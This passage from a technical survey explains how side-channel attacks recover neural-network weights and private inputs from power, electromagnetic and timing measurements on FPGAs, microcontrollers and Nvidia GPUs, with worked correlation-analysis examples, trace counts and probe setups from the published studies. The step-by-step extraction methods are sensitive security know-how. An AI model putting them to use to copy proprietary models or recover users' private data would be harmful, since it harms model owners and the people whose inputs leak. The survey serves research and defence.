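The active attacker doesn't have to know the weights, but does need the use of a device that contains them, because the fingerprints only apply to those nine kernels on that hardware. If the owner retrained the network and the kernels changed, the attacker would have to start again. Wei and colleagues suggest running the kernels in a random order as one defence. They argue that the active attacker could not then put together an accurate fingerprint. This defence relies on different kernels giving different readings.

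The weights probably wouldn't stay secret from such an attacker for long either. Someone who can feed in chosen images and record the power use has the access needed for a correlation attack on the weights. A binarised 3×3 kernel has only 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of weights to test. The researchers didn't attempt this and had no reason to, because the template gave them the image anyway.

Only the silhouette attack works without knowing the weights or having an earlier session with the chip. In the comparison of two kernels, it made almost no difference which one the attacker recorded. However, the attack shows only where the image changes. As long as the power stayed above the threshold, grey and white strokes would look the same in the result, and shading inside an object would not appear.

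### Digits, one circuit and an insider

Both attacks were tested on MNIST digits, which are easy targets. The silhouette method needs a clean and fairly large background, because otherwise there is no large group of low-power cycles and no steep drop from which to set the threshold. MNIST digits have such a background, but most photographs don't. Wei and colleagues point out that some sensitive images also have one, such as X-rays and ultrasound scans, where an outline might be enough to show which organ the doctor was examining.

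The researchers ran both attacks on one mammogram, shrunk to 168×84 pixels. The silhouette preserved the shape of the breast. The template attack, still using the template built from handwritten digits, also showed the tissue getting lighter from the edge towards the centre, as in the original. This is some evidence that a template can work on images unlike those used to build it, but the researchers tested only one image and judged the result by eye. They expect that an attacker without similar images to practise on would need considerably more data.

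The 2018 study did not test colour images. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the accelerator would use three line buffers at the same time. With 3×3 kernels, 36 values would affect the power in each cycle instead of 12, and the template would have to cover far more cases. Etim, Erol and Szefer first reconstructed large colour images from an FPGA's power use in 2026, in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, with machine learning filling in some of the detail.

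The hardware also favoured the attack. The SAKURA-G board is designed for testing power side channels, and the line buffer did one small convolution per cycle while little else was running. The researchers argue that the attack should work on any accelerator with a line buffer, and they cite several. They also say that it can't be applied directly to GPUs or TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), which organise the work differently.

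Wei and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider, someone on the accelerator's design team or at the company that hosts it, who can attach a measuring circuit or hide one in the hardware. They consider this realistic, and it may be for the passive attacker, who needs only one recording. The active attacker needs access to the same accelerator twice, first to run hundreds of known images through it and again when it processes the private image, and the same kernels must be loaded both times.

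## Weights from known inputs and inputs from known weights on microcontrollers, 2018 to 2019

In May 2018, Lejla Batina, Shivam Bhasin, Dirmanto Jap and Stjepan Picek posted a preprint with attacks on multiplication, which every neural network performs, whereas Wei and colleagues had needed an accelerator with a line buffer. Batina and colleagues recorded the electromagnetic emissions of two small processors. They could work out a network's weights if they knew its inputs, and an input from a single trace if they knew the weights.

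Batina, Bhasin and colleagues later published the two results separately. *CSI NN* (2019) extended the attack on weights to larger networks. Three months later, a conference poster, *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks* (2019), presented the attack on inputs.

### A buyer and an eavesdropper

In the preprint, Batina and colleagues describe a different attacker for each attack. The attacker who wants the weights has legally bought a device with a network on it. This attacker doesn't know the architecture or the weights, but can feed the network random inputs and take measurements from the chip as often as necessary.

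The attacker who wants the inputs is an eavesdropper who already knows the network, for example because it is public, while someone else feeds it private data. The attacker can't choose the input or have the chip process it a second time. In the poster's abstract, the researchers say only that the attacker knows the architecture, but the calculation also needs the weights, which the preprint's definition of a known network includes.

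Each attacker knows one of the two numbers in every multiplication, and the researchers present the two attacks as separate scenarios. Neither chip had any protection against side-channel attacks. The researchers knew of no public neural-network software with such protection, and they proposed a few remedies, such as shuffling.

### Two chips and a near-field probe

The researchers developed the method on an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller that gives clean measurements. They then moved to a Cortex-M3, a 32-bit processor design from ARM, on an Arduino Due board running at 84 MHz. This chip works on several instructions at once, and its measurements are noisier. It is also closer to the chips in commercial products such as Fitbit wearables, which use the related Cortex-M4.

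For the recordings, the researchers opened the chips' packages, held a near-field probe (the Langer RF-U 5-2) over the chip and amplified the probe's signal. They argue that the attack would also work on a closed package with better antennas and equipment, but they didn't test this.

Two other details may have made their work easier than a real attacker's. The board signalled when each calculation started and stopped, so they could line up the traces. On the Cortex-M3, they also chose the probe's position by running AES, a cipher whose emissions side-channel researchers know well. An attacker who couldn't load a test program onto the target could run AES on a second chip of the same type.

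### One weight, a byte at a time

The networks stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. For each multiplication, the chip loads an input and a weight, multiplies them and writes the product to memory. The weight is the same on every run, so loading it looks the same in every trace and gives the attacker nothing to correlate. The product changes with the input, so the attack targets the moment the chip stores it. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the chip multiplies, which depends on the hardware and on the compiler (the program that translates source code into the chip's instructions).

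The 8-bit chip handles a 32-bit number as four separate bytes. The number 2.43, for example, looks like this:

| Byte | Contents | Bits for 2.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign and the first seven bits of the exponent | 01000000 |
| 2 | Last bit of the exponent and the first seven bits of the mantissa | 00011011 |
| 3 | Next eight bits of the mantissa | 10000101 |
| 4 | Last eight bits of the mantissa | 00011111 |

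The attacker can run a separate CPA for each of the product's four bytes. *SCA Strikes Back* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2022), a later summary, explains that all four analyses use the same traces and only the predictions change. The first two bytes matter most because they fix the sign, the size and the leading digits.

Guessing only the leading bits of the mantissa works because the leading digits of a product depend mostly on the leading digits of the two factors. The separate step for the sign and exponent also distinguishes a weight from its double. A positive product between 0.5 and 2 has six 1s in its first byte, but one between 2 and 8 has only a single 1. Doubling the weight moves some products past 2, which changes the predicted signal a lot.

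In a first test, the researchers recorded 1,000 traces of a multiplication by 2.43, with random inputs between −1 and 1. They chose a range of guesses from −5 to 5 based on earlier experience with such networks. Because they were looking only for the mantissa at first, they ignored the sign and tested only the 500 or so values from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.01. The correlations were fairly low because the multiplication time varied with the numbers, which spread the signal over several clock cycles. Several candidates also had similar peaks, which the researchers expected to tell apart by recovering the sign and exponent.

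They then guessed the first seven bits of the mantissa directly. This worked for a weight of 1.635 and gave 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. Three of the seven bits recovered for 0.89 were wrong (1100100 instead of 1100011), but CPA had returned the closest value available. The correct bits followed by zeros would have given 0.8867, which is about five times further from the true weight. Neighbouring seven-bit candidates are never more than 0.8% apart, so the closest one is always within about 0.4% of the true weight.

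The researchers later reported that about 200 traces were enough to identify the first two bytes. The noisier Cortex-M3 required about twice as many for a weight of 2.453, and recording the extra 200 took less than a minute. Horváth and colleagues classify both this attack and the later one on inputs as recovering seven bits of a 32-bit number.

An attacker can also recover the remaining bits. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight of 1.43 from the power use of a Cortex-M4. They built templates from 50,000 traces of networks with random weights. They searched first in steps of 0.0001, then 0.000001, and finally through the individual floating-point numbers around the best guess. The attack succeeded in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in all 100 with 263 or more.

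The last bits of the weight were easier to recover than the exponent. In one run, the true weight scored higher than its 1,024 nearest neighbours after seven traces. It took hundreds of traces to rule out the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256, whose products differ from the true ones only in the exponent. The test also favoured the attacker because Fillo and colleagues attacked only the first weight the program uses, and built the templates on the same board they later attacked.

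### Counting neurons and finding where a layer ends

To recover a whole network, the buyer also needs to know how many neurons it has, how they are arranged in layers and which activation function they use. Much of this is visible in a trace, because a microcontroller computes one neuron after another. Each neuron produces a run of multiplications followed by its activation function, and the two look quite different. In the trace of a layer with six neurons, the researchers could count six repetitions of the pattern.

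In a larger network, they could also count the multiplications inside one neuron. One part of the trace showed a pattern of 20 multiplications repeated 50 times, which fits a layer of 50 neurons that receives inputs from a layer of 20.

They identified the activation function by how long it took. They timed 2,000 runs of each of four common functions on the ATmega328P, with random inputs between −2 and 2:

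| Activation function | Shortest time (microseconds) | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Softmax | 724 | 877 | 814 |

ReLU only has to compare a number with zero, while the other activation functions involve exponentials and divisions, which take longer and whose timing depends on the input. Sigmoid and tanh take nearly the same time on average, but tanh is sometimes much faster, and its timing is more symmetrical between positive and negative inputs. Timings differed on the Cortex-M3, but the functions were still distinguishable.

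The boundaries between layers were harder to see, since most layers consist of the same operations. The researchers noticed small features in the traces that might mark a boundary, but they didn't trust these features and used CPA instead.

Suppose the buyer has recovered the weights of the first six neurons and wants to know whether the seventh belongs to the same layer. If it does, it multiplies its weights by the network's inputs, which the buyer chose. If it belongs to the next layer, it multiplies them by the outputs of the first six neurons, which the buyer can now calculate. The buyer runs the attack under both assumptions and accepts the one that gives the higher maximum correlation. Under the wrong assumption, the predicted products are mostly unrelated to the real ones, so even the best candidate has a low correlation. This doubles the calculation but needs no new recordings.

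### From one layer to the next

The buyer knows only the first layer's inputs, because the inputs to deeper layers are computed inside the chip, where the buyer can't see them. Fillo and colleagues give this as a reason for attacking a weight in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input that the weight is multiplied by.

Batina and colleagues dealt with deeper layers by working through the network in order. Once the buyer knows all the weights of a neuron in the first layer, they can calculate its weighted sum for every input they sent, then apply the activation function to get the neuron's output. (A bias is one more unknown number added to a known sum, so the buyer can look for it in a similar way.) Doing this for every neuron in the layer gives the buyer the second layer's inputs in each trace, so they can recover its weights with the same method. They repeat this through the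 last layer.

The random inputs at the start make this possible because they also make each layer's outputs vary from run to run. When ReLU outputs a zero, the next layer's product is zero for any weight, so the buyer learns nothing about the weight from that trace and may need more traces for deeper layers. Any error in a recovered weight also carries over into the calculated inputs of the next layer.

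The work grows in proportion to the number of weights because the buyer searches for them one after another, as an attacker on DES does with the pieces of the key. The researchers' MNIST network had 784 pixels as inputs, four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 200 neurons each, and ten outputs, for a total of about 279,000 weights. To reduce the computation, the researchers give the option of testing only the first two bytes of each 32-bit weight, which leaves 65,536 candidates per weight. With the test for layer boundaries, that makes about 37 billion correlations for the whole network. Guessing the exponent and the mantissa separately would greatly reduce this number.

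The researchers describe the effort required as linear in the size of the network. This is true if size means the number of weights, but doubling the number of neurons in every layer of a fully connected network roughly quadruples the number of weights.

Recording takes less extra effort than calculation, because every trace of a full inference contains all the layers. But the traces of larger networks became too long for the oscilloscope. One network's 9.8-millisecond inference produced a trace of about 4.6 million readings. The researchers therefore recorded two neighbouring layers at a time, which they needed anyway to find the boundary between them. They averaged ten recordings for each trace to reduce noise, which brought the time per trace to just over a second. They also had to realign the traces for every neuron they attacked.

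### How well the recovered networks worked

In *CSI NN*, the researchers recovered three networks from the Cortex-M3 and compared them with the originals:

| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Predicting Hamming weights from side-channel recordings of a cipher | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons each | MNIST digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
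| Three convolutional layers, three pooling layers, one fully connected layer | CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten categories | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The researchers chose the first network because security laboratories train similar networks, which they keep secret, to test payment cards and other products. Someone who copied such a network could use it to attack devices. The accuracy of 60.9% compares with about 27% for always picking the most common of the nine possible answers.

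The recovered digit network got one more of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong than the original did. Its weights were off by 0.0025 on average. Rounding every weight perfectly to the nearest 0.01 would give the same average error, so the spacing of the guesses may account for all of it. On CIFAR-10, the recovered network got about 36 more of the 10,000 images wrong than the original did.

Two networks can be equally accurate but misclassify different images, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that a copy is faithful. With a weight error this small, though, the original and the copy probably gave the same answer for almost all the images.

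The CIFAR-10 network was the hardest to recover. It ran on CMSIS-NN, ARM's neural network library for small processors, which stores numbers in an 8-bit fixed-point format. When the researchers targeted the product as the chip first stored it, in a wide temporary variable, the correlation for the right weight was only about 0.1 and they needed around 50,000 traces. They had expected whole-number inputs to make the attack easier, since there is no mantissa to recover. If the program converted the product to 8 bits after the multiplication, they could target that value instead, with a correlation of about 0.34, and 10,000 traces were enough.

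Distinguishing those correlations from chance would take only about 1,600 and 140 traces by the rule of thumb N ≈ (4/ρ)², but the researchers also had to distinguish the correct weight from others close to it.

Pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, have no weights, so the buyer only needs to identify the type of pooling. Max pooling compares values to find the largest, while average pooling adds and divides, so the two are easy to tell apart.

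### An input from one trace

The eavesdropper does the same calculation as the buyer, but uses known weights to recover the input. Because the input changes from one inference to the next, the eavesdropper has only one trace of each input and can't average ten recordings to reduce the noise.

Working backwards from the network's output wouldn't get around this. According to the preprint, the system of equations quickly becomes unmanageable in a complex network, and ReLU can't be inverted because it turns every negative number into zero.

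Batina and colleagues therefore used horizontal analysis. They cut the trace into one slice for each first-layer weight that multiplies the unknown input, and ran CPA on the slices. To recover a whole image, an attacker repeats this for every pixel.

On the ATmega328P, about 20 multiplications were enough for the attack, which a first layer of 20 neurons would provide. The researchers conclude that the attack works very well with at least 40 neurons. Few practical networks have first layers that small. Méndez Real and Salvador later described 40 neurons as a minimum, which is stricter than the measured figure of 20.

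Twenty slices is very few for a correlation attack. By the same rule of thumb, the right guess would need a correlation of about 0.9 to stand out from chance. This is plausible for a simple chip with an open package and a probe directly above it, but a noisier chip would need more slices. The eavesdropper also can't choose the weights, whereas the buyer can choose inputs that vary widely. If many first-layer weights were similar, the slices would look alike and contain less information.

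For the 2019 poster, the researchers ran the attack on the Cortex-M3 with a much wider first layer. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, it had 500 neurons, and the inputs were MNIST digits with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. With 500 slices per pixel, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough to stand out. The researchers counted a pixel as recovered if its value was correct to two decimal places, or about two or three of MNIST's 256 brightness levels, which would be more than enough precision to read a digit.

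However, most pixels in an MNIST image are black and have the value 0. Their product with any weight is 0, so the slices hardly differ and CPA has almost no variation to correlate. An attacker would have to recognise black pixels by how little their slices differ.

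## From one weight to a whole model, 2019 to 2024

Batina and colleagues copied whole networks, but from a processor that computes one product at a time, and with weights accurate to about two decimal places. Horváth and colleagues note that most other attacks of these years were demonstrated on a single 3×3 kernel, which has nine weights. Scaling up is hard because accelerators compute many products at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the signal of any single one. Signs and biases are also harder to recover than the sizes of the weights, and errors in one layer spoil the calculations for the next.

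### Following partial sums down a grid of multipliers

A systolic array is a grid of multipliers that pass partial sums along. In a common design, each multiplier holds one weight. In every clock cycle it multiplies that weight by an input, adds the partial sum from the neighbour above and stores the total in a register, which the neighbour below reads in the next cycle. Google's TPUs use large arrays of this kind.

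*Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021), which follows a 2020 conference paper, describes an attack on a 3×3 array with 8-bit integer weights on an FPGA. The attacker knows the inputs, the architecture and the hardware design, so they can work out which register holds which partial sum in each cycle. The attack chains correlation power analyses that predict the Hamming distance in one multiplier's register after another.

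Take the weights 3, −2 and 5 from the earlier example and put them in one column. The inputs 4, 1 and 2 leave 12, 10 and 20 in its three registers. If the next inputs are 6, 2 and 1, the registers change to 18, 14 and 19. The attacker starts at the top, where the change from 12 to 18 flips four bits. Once the attacker has the weight 3, both 12 and 18 are known numbers, and the second weight is the only unknown in the second register. A guess of −2 predicts a change from 10 to 14, which flips one bit, while a guess of −1 predicts a change from 11 to 16, which flips four. (The tie between a weight and its double remains, because the column's sum starts at zero.)

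Going down the column this way means testing 3 × 256 = 768 candidates, instead of the almost 17 million needed to guess all three weights together. Méndez Real and Salvador report that the chained attack also did better than ordinary CPA.

Nine multipliers are very few, though. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), the other multipliers in such an array process different inputs, so their power use is independent of the targeted one's and is noise to the attacker. By the square-root rule of Brier and colleagues, an attacker who can predict the power use of only one of nine equal multipliers needs nine times as many traces as for a single multiplier alone. For a 256×256 array, the size in Google's first TPU, the attacker would need 65,536 times as many.

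An attacker who can choose the inputs can reduce the noise from some of the other multipliers by sending them zeros. Gongye and colleagues, cited in the 2026 paper, found that CPA on a highly parallel accelerator worked only for convolutional kernels, and only when all inputs but one were set to zero.

### Four binary weights per guess

Some accelerators use an adder tree instead of a chain of partial sums. The tree adds the products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one total remains. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) attacked a design like this on an FPGA before proposing a defence for it. Their network classified MNIST digits with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and its weights were all 1 or −1. The tree had ten stages and could add as many as 1,024 numbers in parallel.

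The attacker knows the hardware design and the inputs, which can be random, and doesn't need to see the network's outputs. In the first layer, a register in the tree's second stage holds the sum of four pixels, each added or subtracted depending on its weight, so 16 guesses cover every combination of four weights. Attacking a later stage would cover more weights at once but take more guesses, 256 in the third stage and 65,536 in the fourth.

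Dubey and colleagues wrote a simulator that calculates how many register bits flip in each clock cycle for every guess at the weights, then correlated these predictions with the measured power. The right guess stood out with 99.99% confidence after about 45,000 traces. The paper's abstract mentions attacks with 200 traces, but the experiment on the weights took far more. By the usual rule of thumb, needing 45,000 traces implies a correlation of about 0.02, so the predicted bit flips accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in the signal. This is unsurprising because hundreds of other registers switch in the same cycle.

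One wrong guess, with all four signs reversed, also produced a clear peak. Reversing the signs turns a sum of 190 into −190, and in the usual format for signed numbers, negating a value flips nearly all its bits. Two successive sums therefore differ in about the same number of bits whether or not the signs are reversed. Dubey and colleagues had expected this second peak and say that it doesn't affect the attack.

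The attacker can reuse the same traces for every other group of four. The first layer has about 803,000 weights (784 × 1,024), and testing them all takes about 3.2 million predictions, which is little work for a computer. Dubey and colleagues say an attacker could repeat this for all the layers and find each bias by attacking the step that adds it to the total. They demonstrated the recovery of individual groups of weights, but not a whole network.

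### Every bit of a weight, its sign and the bias

Batina and colleagues had recovered 32-bit floating-point weights only approximately, a limitation that doesn't arise with binary weights. In *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) investigated how precisely the method could recover floating-point weights. They used a Cortex-M7, a more powerful microcontroller than the earlier targets, with hardware for floating-point arithmetic. They recorded its electromagnetic emissions without opening the chip's package.

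The search starts with the exponent and the first eight bits of the mantissa, which together have 65,536 combinations. The attacker discards values that are implausible for a weight, such as those outside the range 0 to 5, runs CPA on the rest and keeps the five best candidates. The next round tests values in a narrow interval around each of the five, using all 32 bits. The interval shrinks in every round, from 5 to 0.05, 0.001 and 0.00002.

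Joud and colleagues recorded 150,000 traces of a single multiplication, averaged them in groups of 50, and recovered a weight of 0.793281 with an error of about 0.00000004. For a neuron with four inputs, the errors stayed below 0.0000004. In simulations with moderate noise, their estimates were within a millionth of the true value more than 90% of the time.

This procedure often finds only the size of a weight, not its sign. After ReLU, every input to the next layer is zero or positive, so the product's sign bit is the same on every run, and a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Joud and colleagues therefore tracked the running total. With inputs of 4 and 1 and weights of size 3 and 2, the size of the total goes from 12 to 14 if the signs are equal and to 10 if they are opposite. This shows the attacker whether each weight has the same sign as the one before. The attacker then gets the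 first sign from the neuron's output, since ReLU turns a negative total into zero.

In low-noise simulations of 5,000 neurons, the attack assigned 91.6% of the signs correctly, but got every sign right in only 78.8% of the neurons. On the real chip, it recovered all 20 weights of a small layer with the right signs. Signs were easier to find in that layer because it had both positive and negative inputs, as a network's first layer can.

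The bias was much harder. It never multiplies an input, so the attacker can only look for it in the sum, and floating-point addition drops the last digits of the smaller number when the two differ greatly in size. In the 32-bit format, adding 0.01 to a million leaves exactly a million. The attacker feeds in inputs of widely varying sizes to expose the weights, and these inputs tend to make the sum so large that the bias disappears in the rounding. In another simulation, Joud and colleagues looked for weights and biases together:

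| Largest error allowed | Weights recovered | Biases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 81.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 56.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.0001 | 93.7% | 19.7% |

These percentages cover only the weights and biases whose sign was recovered correctly, which was more than 92% of each. Each neuron has only one bias, but an attacker who gets it wrong also gets the neuron's output wrong, and therefore the inputs to the next layer. Some programs start the sum from the bias instead of adding it at the end, so the attacker has to find the bias before any of the weights.

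Joud and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the problem. They wrote their own inference code and compiled it without optimisation, so that the chip stored every product in memory. Batina and colleagues could recognise individual multiplications by eye on a simpler chip, but Joud and colleagues hardly could on theirs, so they assumed that the attacker could use a second device to learn where to look in the trace. Their largest network was untrained and had five hidden layers but only 64 weights, all positive, and no biases. They left functional models, convolutional layers and standard inference software to future work, and question whether anyone can extract a complete modern model in practice.

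### Weights from the time a calculation takes

Maji and colleagues had recovered biases a year earlier, using running times and simple power analysis instead of the Hamming weight of the data. Their main target was the ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller that Batina and colleagues also used. It does floating-point arithmetic in software. Maji and colleagues used the power trace mostly to see when each operation started and ended. The attack assumes the attacker knows the network's architecture and the order of its operations, and can feed it any input in the right format, such as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

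On this chip, the time a multiplication takes depends on the mantissas of the two numbers, not their exponents. Maji and colleagues measured the times beforehand for 128 input mantissas and 128 weight mantissas. Each weight mantissa had a unique pattern of times, so an attacker can time the multiplication of an unknown weight by many inputs and match the pattern to these measurements to find the weight's mantissa.

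They recovered the exponent and the bias from the running time of ReLU, which takes longer for a negative total than for a positive one. The attacker sets all inputs but one to zero and raises the remaining one step by step from 0 to 255. In one example, the weight is about 0.26 and the bias about −51. The total stays negative until the input reaches 196, when the weight times the input roughly cancels the bias and ReLU gets faster. Another weight of the same neuron makes the total change sign at 173, so it is about 196/173, or 1.13, times as large as the first. If a weight can't change the sign on its own, the attacker sets a second input, whose weight is already known, to 255 and tries again.

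This recovers the ratios between the weights and the bias, but not their absolute size. In the example, every recovered value was four times too large. CPA has the same ambiguity between 5 and 10, but here it does no harm. The neuron's output is also four times too large, and the network's final answer depends only on which output is the largest.

Maji and colleagues recovered all the weights and biases of a very small, two-layer MNIST network in three number formats. The recovered values were within 1% of the true ones for floating-point numbers and exact for fixed-point and binary numbers. The attack depends on calculations that vary in duration. Joud and colleagues deliberately removed that variation from their target by using the chip's floating-point hardware, which does a calculation in a single clock cycle, and a version of ReLU that always takes the same amount of time.

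### Inputs from the same timings

The attack on inputs assumes an eavesdropper like the one Batina and colleagues described. Maji and colleagues give the example of a fitness tracker that classifies its wearer's heart signal. The attacker must already have measured the same kind of device and must know the first layer's weights, which may be public or come from the attack on weights.

The attacker then uses the timing table in reverse to recover the input. The first layer multiplies each unknown pixel by many different weights, and the times of those multiplications form a pattern that identifies the pixel's mantissa. Before multiplying, the chip converts the pixel from an integer to floating point, and the duration of that conversion reveals the exponent. As in horizontal analysis, one run of the network is enough.

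A second method recovers the input without using the weights. Some programs divide every pixel by 255 before the network starts. When the chip does this division in software, it computes the result one bit at a time, with an extra subtraction for each bit that is 1. Each 1 shows up in the power trace as a double peak, so the attacker can read the result directly.

Maji and colleagues recovered test images exactly with both methods, including colour photographs of a dog and a car. Wei and colleagues, and Batina and colleagues in their attack on inputs, had worked mostly with handwritten digits. The results carried over poorly to other chips. The first method was hard to use on a Cortex-M0+ and on a chip based on RISC-V, an open processor design, because the conversion time revealed almost nothing or didn't vary. The division still revealed the pixels on the Cortex-M0+, but not on the RISC-V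 chip, whose hardware divider always takes 32 cycles.

### How errors add up

Horváth and colleagues argued in 2024 that small errors in recovered weights grow with depth and that nobody had studied the effect in large networks.

Their analysis treats the errors in the first layer's results as random, with mean zero and variance σ². In MobileNet, a compact image network, each value in the second layer depends by their count on 27 kernel values from the first. The variances of independent errors add, so the error in the second layer has a variance of about 27σ², and its typical size is about five times (√27) that of an error in the first. This estimate is rough because it ignores that the network multiplies each error by a weight, which is often much smaller than 1, and that ReLU removes some errors completely.

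In simulations, Horváth and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the networks' accuracy with the correlation between the original and the noisy weights. MobileNet needed a correlation of about 0.9994 to keep an accuracy of 77.8%. They compared this correlation with the 99.75% accuracy of the best published attacks, and concluded that existing methods couldn't produce a working copy of MobileNet.

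If the noise is independent of the weights, a correlation of 0.9994 means that the typical error is about 3.5% of the weights' standard deviation. A correlation of 0.9975 would mean about 7%. But Horváth and colleagues don't say where the 99.75% comes from or whether it is a correlation, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure may come from the average weight error of 0.0025 that Batina and colleagues reported for their digit network, since 1 − 0.0025 is 0.9975. In that case the two numbers measure different things. An average error of 0.0025 would be small enough even for MobileNet if its weights had a standard deviation above about 0.08, but too large if the standard deviation were smaller.

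Depth affects a network's sensitivity to noise, but so do other factors. Among ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which share a design, the deeper networks were more sensitive. However, DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, needed a correlation of only 0.997 to stay above 80% accuracy, while MobileNet, with 27 layers, needed 0.9995. By the standard that rules out copying MobileNet, the published attacks would already be accurate enough to copy DenseNet-121.

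### Copying all the layers in simulation

Adding the same kind of noise to every weight is not the same as extracting a network layer by layer. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated the extraction itself on trained networks with 16-bit floating-point weights. They gave their attacker perfect traces, containing exactly the Hamming distance of every partial sum and no noise, and tested how many the attacker needed for a copy as accurate as the original on CIFAR-10:

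| Network | Layers to extract | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For comparison, fewer than ten such traces are enough to recover a complete AES key. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have about the same number of weights, so ResNet-18 seems to be much harder to recover because it is deeper.

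Growing errors turned out not to be the main reason. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest step the number format allows and followed the partial sums. After only a few more additions, over 80% of the sums were identical to the originals. The rounding that hides a bias also wipes out small errors. It also means an exact copy can't be recovered, because neighbouring values of a weight often lead to the same sums. Even 150,000 perfect traces weren't enough to recover every bit of the small network.

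The bigger problem was that values in the deeper layers varied too little for CPA to work well. An image classifier reduces very different pictures to similar internal values, many of them zero. Photographs like those in the training data worked much better as inputs than the random numbers used in earlier attacks. Targeting each weight at the image position where its inputs varied most made an attack on VGG-11 feasible. Networks with random weights behaved quite differently from trained ones, so results from untrained test networks, such as the one Joud and colleagues used, may not apply to trained networks.

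The sign problem also came back. The copy of the small network was less accurate with 6,000 and 7,000 traces than with 5,000, because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights of one neuron in the last layer. As a result, the copy consistently got one category wrong. An attacker with a few labelled pictures would notice this and could flip the signs back.

A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the small network from 5,000 to about 200,000. With noise as strong as Qaiss and colleagues estimated for a published attack on a GPU, they recovered only about a third of the first layer's weights exactly, and under 2% of the second layer's, from more than 12 million traces.

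An incomplete or imperfect copy can still be useful. Horváth and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker can train a stolen model further on their own data, and that the copy keeps working even if the owner later changes the original's weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested a version of this by keeping the layers that the attack had recovered well, resetting the others and training those on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy. Images altered to fool these copies also fooled the original more often than images altered to fool a model trained from scratch. An attacker can tell where to stop extracting, because at the first layer where extraction fails, the best guess for a weight no longer stands out from the other guesses.

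## Weights from GPUs and commercial accelerators, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, researchers had used physical side channels to recover the architecture of networks running on GPUs, but they had recovered weights only from microcontrollers and FPGAs. In 2023, the preprint *BarraCUDA* showed that GPUs, which run most neural networks, leak weights too. It appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and some of the same researchers followed it with *Kraken* in 2026.

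### Why a GPU is harder to attack than a microcontroller

A GPU divides its work into threads, which do the same calculation on different data. It runs the threads in groups of 32, called warps, on blocks of circuitry called streaming multiprocessors. In the GPUs that Horvath and colleagues attacked for *BarraCUDA*, each block can start instructions for four warps per clock cycle. An attacker who predicts one thread's result therefore has to treat the work of up to 127 others as noise.

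Timing also varies more on a GPU. A simple microcontroller runs the same instructions in the same order every time, so a given multiplication happens at nearly the same point in every trace. A GPU starts warps as they become ready, and its clock isn't perfectly steady, so the same partial sum can appear at slightly different points in different traces. The attacker has to realign the traces before computing correlations.

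Another obstacle is that the software is closed. TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for running trained networks quickly, picks the fastest of several ready-made programs for each layer, and the researchers had no source code for these programs. An attacker needs to know the order in which the program adds up the products, because each guess builds on the previous partial sum. The researchers worked out this order by using an Nvidia tool to convert the compiled program into readable machine instructions.

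The number format determines how many weights an attacker has to guess at once. For 16-bit floating-point numbers, one instruction computes two products and adds them to two separate running totals, so each total depends on one new weight at a time, as in the attacks on microcontrollers. For 8-bit integers, one instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all four products to a single total.

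If the weights are 3, −2, 5 and 7 and the inputs are 4, 1, 2 and 3, the products are 12, −2, 10 and 21, but only their sum, 41, reaches the register. To predict how many bits flip there, the attacker has to guess all four weights together, from 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) candidates.

### Finding where and when a weight leaks

*BarraCUDA* targeted the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers for devices such as cameras and drones. The attacker has the target device and an identical second one, knows the network's architecture and inputs, and can open the case and place a probe inside.

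The researchers removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with a fan. On the Jetson Nano, they got a usable signal at several places on the chip, but they chose a spot between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit because it was easier to find. On the Orin Nano, their probe picked up no signal from the GPU at the chip's surface, so they again measured at nearby capacitors. A probe for higher frequencies worked above that chip.

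An oscilloscope took 10 billion readings per second. A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano contained 400,000 readings, and only a few of them depended on any particular weight. To find those few, the researchers used a leakage test, a standard check on whether a signal depends on a secret at all. They loaded a network with weights of their own onto a practice device and recorded two sets of traces. The inputs were the same throughout. In one set, the target weight never changed, and in the other it took a new random value for each trace. They then compared the two sets at every point in time with Welch's t-test:

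t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

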